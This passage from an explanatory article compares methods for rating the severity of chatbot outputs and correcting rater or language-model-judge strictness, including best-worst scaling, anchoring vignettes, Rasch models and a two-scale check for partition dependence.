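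(times chosen as most − times chosen as least) / times shown

If an output appears in eight sets, and raters call it the most severe three times and the least severe once, it scores (3 − 1)/8, or 0.25.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared best-worst scaling with their −4 to +4 rating scale on 3,207 terms, collecting about 64,000 annotations with each. They tested repeatability, not accuracy, by repeatedly splitting each method's annotations into two random halves and correlating the resulting rankings. The average correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for the rating scale. The gap was much larger for 83 positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "nothing wrong", where the correlations were 0.79 and 0.17 respectively.

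Best-worst scaling also reached a correlation of 0.95 with 30% as many annotations as the rating scale, three per term instead of ten. But each annotation requires reading four terms, so raters read 12 terms for every 10 they would read with the rating scale. This matters little for single words, but reading long chatbot answers takes most of an annotator's time, so the saving could disappear.

AI researchers have begun to use best-worst scaling. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) collected 718 best-worst comparisons to measure how intense praise is. *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025) had language models make the choices. Two of the models agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.54 for the best text and 0.36 for the best and worst choices together.

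The main drawback is that the scores are relative. Each comparison adds one point to one item's total and subtracts one from another's, so if all items appear equally often, the average score is 0. A batch of mild insults would therefore have the same average as a batch of recipes for poison.

An item's score also depends mostly on its rank in the batch. If raters make no mistakes and the sets of four are random, an output that ranks above a share F of the batch is the most severe in its set with probability F³ and the least severe with probability (1 − F)³. The chatbot's advice about a missed dose ranked above 80% of a mostly harmless batch, so it would score about +0.50. In the batch from an attack on the chatbot's safeguards, it ranked above only 20% and would score about −0.50.

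A developer can use best-worst scaling to find out which of two chatbots produces worse outputs, as long as outputs from both appear in the same sets. The method can't show how often either chatbot causes serious harm unless the sets also include reference outputs whose severity is already established.

### Sliders

A slider still collects absolute ratings but lets the rater choose any point on a line. If a developer later divides the line into bands, splitting the top band in two cannot change its total share of the ratings, because the raters never saw the bands. The ends of the slider can still influence raters, and people and language models may create levels by favouring round numbers.

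Adding more levels to a scale improves precision only slightly. Sun and colleagues cite a 1982 calculation in which rounding to seven levels reduces a correlation to about 94.5% of its true value, compared with 99.9% for 100 levels. A true correlation of 0.40 would fall to 0.38 with seven levels. In the 2024 mood study, which randomly assigned people to a slider or seven options, moods correlated more strongly with measures of psychological problems when people used the slider. By the 1982 calculation, less rounding could strengthen a correlation by only about 6%.

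### Anchoring vignettes

Another approach is to measure how each person uses the scale. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, asked people how much say they had in government, on five levels from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". People then used the same levels to rate invented characters described in short passages called anchoring vignettes. All the characters lack clean drinking water, but only some have political ways of getting it. Since everyone reads about the same characters, differences in their ratings reveal differences in how they use the levels.

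The simplest correction replaces a person's self-rating with its position among her ratings of the characters. With three characters, there are seven positions: below the lowest, equal to the lowest, between the lowest and the middle, and so on.

King and colleagues tested this correction with 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico, where voters had recently removed the ruling party in a free election. Mexican respondents reported having less say in government than Chinese respondents did, but the correction reversed this result. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of a character who cannot vote and "suffers in silence".

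A safety team could use reference answers in the same way. Suppose two annotators both rate the missed-dose advice as "moderate". One rates a reference answer containing a crude insult as "minor", while the other rates it as "moderate". Only the first annotator rates the advice as worse than the insult. Rating five reference answers adds little work for someone who rates hundreds of outputs, although a four-level scale will produce many ties.

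The correction depends on two assumptions. *Response consistency* means that a person uses the levels the same way for the vignettes as for everything else she rates. *Vignette equivalence* means that everyone perceives a vignette the same way, apart from random error. Response consistency may be easier to achieve with annotators than with survey respondents, because annotators don't have to rate themselves.

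However, partition dependence could violate response consistency. If the reference answers are all clear cases, splitting "moderate" could change the ratings of difficult outputs but not those of the reference answers, and the correction would miss the effect. The reference answers should therefore include some difficult cases, even though people are more likely to perceive those differently from one another.

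King and colleagues also developed a statistical model that needs vignette ratings from only a random subset of people. A later paper, *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses*, adds methods for choosing vignettes and reducing their cost.

### Ordered models with thresholds

That statistical model belongs to a family called ordered models, as does the reward model by Afsharrad and colleagues that learns its thresholds. In a common version, the probability of level *k* is

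Φ((τₖ − θ)/σ) − Φ((τₖ₋₁ − θ)/σ)

where θ is the output's true severity, σ is the typical size of the rater's error, and τₖ₋₁ and τₖ are the thresholds at the bottom and top of the level. Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value.

The annotator from the first section has thresholds at 20, 45 and 80. Suppose the missed-dose advice has a true severity of 48 and her typical error is 10. Under the model, she has a 62% chance of marking it "moderate" and a 38% chance of marking it "minor".

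One annotator's ratings alone cannot show whether she is harsh or the outputs she rated are bad. Adding 10 to every severity and every threshold leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Separating the two explanations requires annotators to rate some of the same outputs or vignettes.

### The many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model separates an output's severity from the effects of the question and the rater. It predicts the odds of choosing one level over the level below:

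log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ

- θₙ is how strongly output *n* has the quality being measured.
- δᵢ, the item term, is how hard it is to get a high rating on question *i*. A comment needs to be much worse to score highly on a question about genocide than on one about insults.
- αⱼ, the rater term, is how reluctant rater *j* is to choose higher levels.
- τₖ, the threshold term, is how hard it is to move from level *k* − 1 to level *k*.

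Suppose θ is 1, δ is 0.5, and both α and the threshold term are 0. The log-odds are 0.5, so the rater is 1.65 times as likely to choose the higher level as the lower one. For a rater whose α is 1, the ratio falls to 0.61. A rater's α is the same for every output, so it corrects for strictness. The threshold terms estimate the spacing of the levels, but all raters share them in this basic version, so the model cannot correct for one rater's unusual spacing.

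*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, August 2026) used the model to compare nine language models with human raters of hate speech. The comments came from a set of 50,070 that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions. All nine language models rated comments as more hateful than the median person did. In a larger group of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to choose hateful levels less readily.

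The thresholds should rise from one level to the next, because "strongly agree" should require a more hateful comment than "agree". They were out of order on the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide, which means that at least one level on each question was never the most likely choice, however hateful the comment was. The models still agreed well about violence, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.758, so agreement between judges doesn't show that all the levels are useful.

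Sachdeva and Boudol suggest merging levels whose thresholds are out of order. This can make the recorded data easier to interpret but, as with Microsoft's severity levels, it doesn't show how raters would have used a shorter scale.

A rater's estimated strictness also depends on the prompt. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, four of the nine models became significantly less likely to choose higher levels. For one of them, the odds of each step up fell by almost half.

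### Correcting the strictness of essay judges

Another August 2026 application, *LLM Judges as Raters*, used 110,571 requests to language models. Twelve judges scored 977 Brazilian essays three times each, and most of them also scored English essays. Their strictness on the Brazilian essays varied by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, from 30 points above the human scores to 189 below. Correlations with the human scores barely reflected these differences, as all were between 0.47 and 0.56.

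Correcting for strictness did not produce a reliable reversal on the leaderboard. But this leaderboard ranked judges by their agreement with people, not writers by their scores. The largest reversal was 0.029 on the agreement measure, and the test could detect only reversals above about 0.11, so smaller ones may have been real.

If one judge scores every chatbot, subtracting the same number from all the scores can't change the chatbots' order. A judge's strictness matters more when different judges score different chatbots, or when a decision depends on an absolute score. In one study with a pass mark of 600, a judge wrongly failed 56% of all essays, based on the human scores. The study estimated the average difference between the judge's scores and the human scores on 100 essays, then subtracted it from the judge's scores on the rest. Wrongful fails dropped to 10%, but wrongful passes rose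 from 1% to 16%, so the judge still misclassified 26% of the essays.

Subtracting an average gap corrects only for strictness. On two of the four sets of English essays, judges were relatively harsher on better essays, even after allowing for errors in the human scores. The third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the opposite. A correction for spacing therefore needs data from the task at hand. More flexible corrections also need more data. With 100 essays, a method that matched the whole distribution of scores left larger errors than subtracting the average gap.

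### Bias-bounded evaluation

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, proposed a way to limit the effect of biases without identifying their causes. Their method, published in March 2026, first measures how far a judge's scores move after changes that shouldn't matter, such as reformatting an answer. It then pulls all the scores toward a central value and adds random noise. The result carries a guarantee:

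Pr(distance between the two sets of scores > τ) ≤ δ

Here τ is the largest acceptable movement, not a threshold between levels, and δ is the accepted chance of exceeding it. On 500 difficult chatbot prompts, the adjusted scores still correlated with the original rankings at 0.61 to 0.99, mostly above 0.80. The strength of the guarantee in these tests is unclear because the paper gives τ as 0.5 in some places and 0.05 in another.

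The guarantee also does not ensure accuracy, because the method meets it by shrinking real differences along with the bias. Suppose reformatting typically moves the scores by 0.35, and a developer accepts a 1% chance of a movement above 0.5. The theorem requires the typical movement to be below about 0.035, so the method must shrink every difference to a tenth of its size. A real difference of 1 point between two chatbots then becomes 0.1.

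The noise does not strengthen this guarantee. The theorem sets an upper limit on the noise, and Feuer and colleagues note that using less makes the scores more useful. They do not claim that the scores are accurate. The guarantee covers only one fixed set of outputs and biases no larger than those measured. A developer who measured the effect of changing the scale would still have to adapt the method, because it defines a small change as a change to one answer, while a new scale affects every answer.

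### Correcting a shift and finding its cause

The methods differ in whether they can correct strictness, correct spacing or reveal partition dependence:

| Method | Strictness | Spacing | Partition dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined levels and examples | Can reduce differences | Can reduce errors | Cannot detect it on one scale |
| Checklist | Can reduce differences | Depends on the points for each criterion | Detectable by varying how criteria are split |
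| Best-worst scaling | Removes it | Replaces it with mostly relative positions | Has no levels to split |
| Slider | Leaves it | Avoids fixed levels, but distances may be uneven | Has no printed levels to split |
| Anchoring vignettes | Corrects it | Corrects it between reference points | Cannot detect it on one scale |
| Ordered or Rasch model | Corrects it if raters share outputs | Estimates it | Detectable only with data from differently split scales |
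| Bias-bounded evaluation | Leaves it | Leaves it | Cannot detect it |
| Random assignment to split scales | Leaves it | Leaves it | Can detect it |

Scoring in both directions and correcting for favourite numbers address a judge's preference for certain digits. Response sets address the problem of having to choose one level when several are reasonable.

A statistical model of ratings from a single scale cannot reveal partition dependence, because it can fit almost any distribution of ratings by moving the thresholds. Detecting the effect requires comparable ratings from scales that divide the same range differently.

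### A two-scale check

A team can run such a comparison before relying on a new scale:

1. Select a calibration sample with outputs from every chatbot, including some that are hard to judge.
2. Randomly assign raters to the four-level severity scale or to the version that splits "moderate", with the same outer boundaries. A language-model judge can score every output on both scales in fresh prompts.
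3. Estimate the thresholds on each scale, treating the outputs' true severity as the same on both.
4. Compare the chatbots' order and the share of outputs above the cutoff for a decision.

Suppose the four-level scale gives chatbot A the familiar ratings of 40% none, 30% minor, 20% moderate and 10% severe. The table shows three possible results on the five-level scale. The thresholds assume that true severity follows a bell curve, and they are in standard deviations from A's average output:

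| Chatbot A | Rounding only | Harsher raters | Weight of 0.3 on equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 36.8% | 38.5% |
| Minor | 30.0% | 30.2% | 28.5% |
| Moderate and serious combined | 20.0% | 21.4% | 24.5% |
| Severe | 10.0% | 11.6% | 8.5% |
| Moderate or worse | 30.0% | 33.0% | 33.0% |
| Threshold between minor and moderate | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Threshold below severe | 1.28 | 1.20 | 1.37 |

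Harsher raters and partition dependence both raise the share rated moderate or worse to 33%, so they can be distinguished by the thresholds but not by that share. Harsher raters lower every threshold, while partition dependence's pull toward equal shares widens the range of the split level in both directions.

New wording could also widen that range, so a second experiment could split "minor" into two levels instead. If partition dependence is the cause, the extra ratings should go to those two levels. If the judge is a language model, it should also score with the numbers reversed, to rule out a bias towards particular numbers.

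Suppose chatbot B has 23% of its outputs rated moderate or worse on the four-level scale. With the same weight on equal shares, the figure rises to 26% on the five-level scale. B still looks safer than A on both scales. But if the developer releases only chatbots that score below 25%, B passes on the four-level scale and fails on the five-level one. The developer should therefore report both percentages as well as the ranking.

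A small calibration sample can miss such a change. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 33% requires about 3,800 independent ratings per scale. The combined share of the split level is a more sensitive measure and requires only about 1,300 ratings per scale. If the two scales disagree, the team can find out which is more accurate only by testing them on outputs whose severity it has established in some other way, such as by having doctors work out what would happen to a patient who followed the advice.
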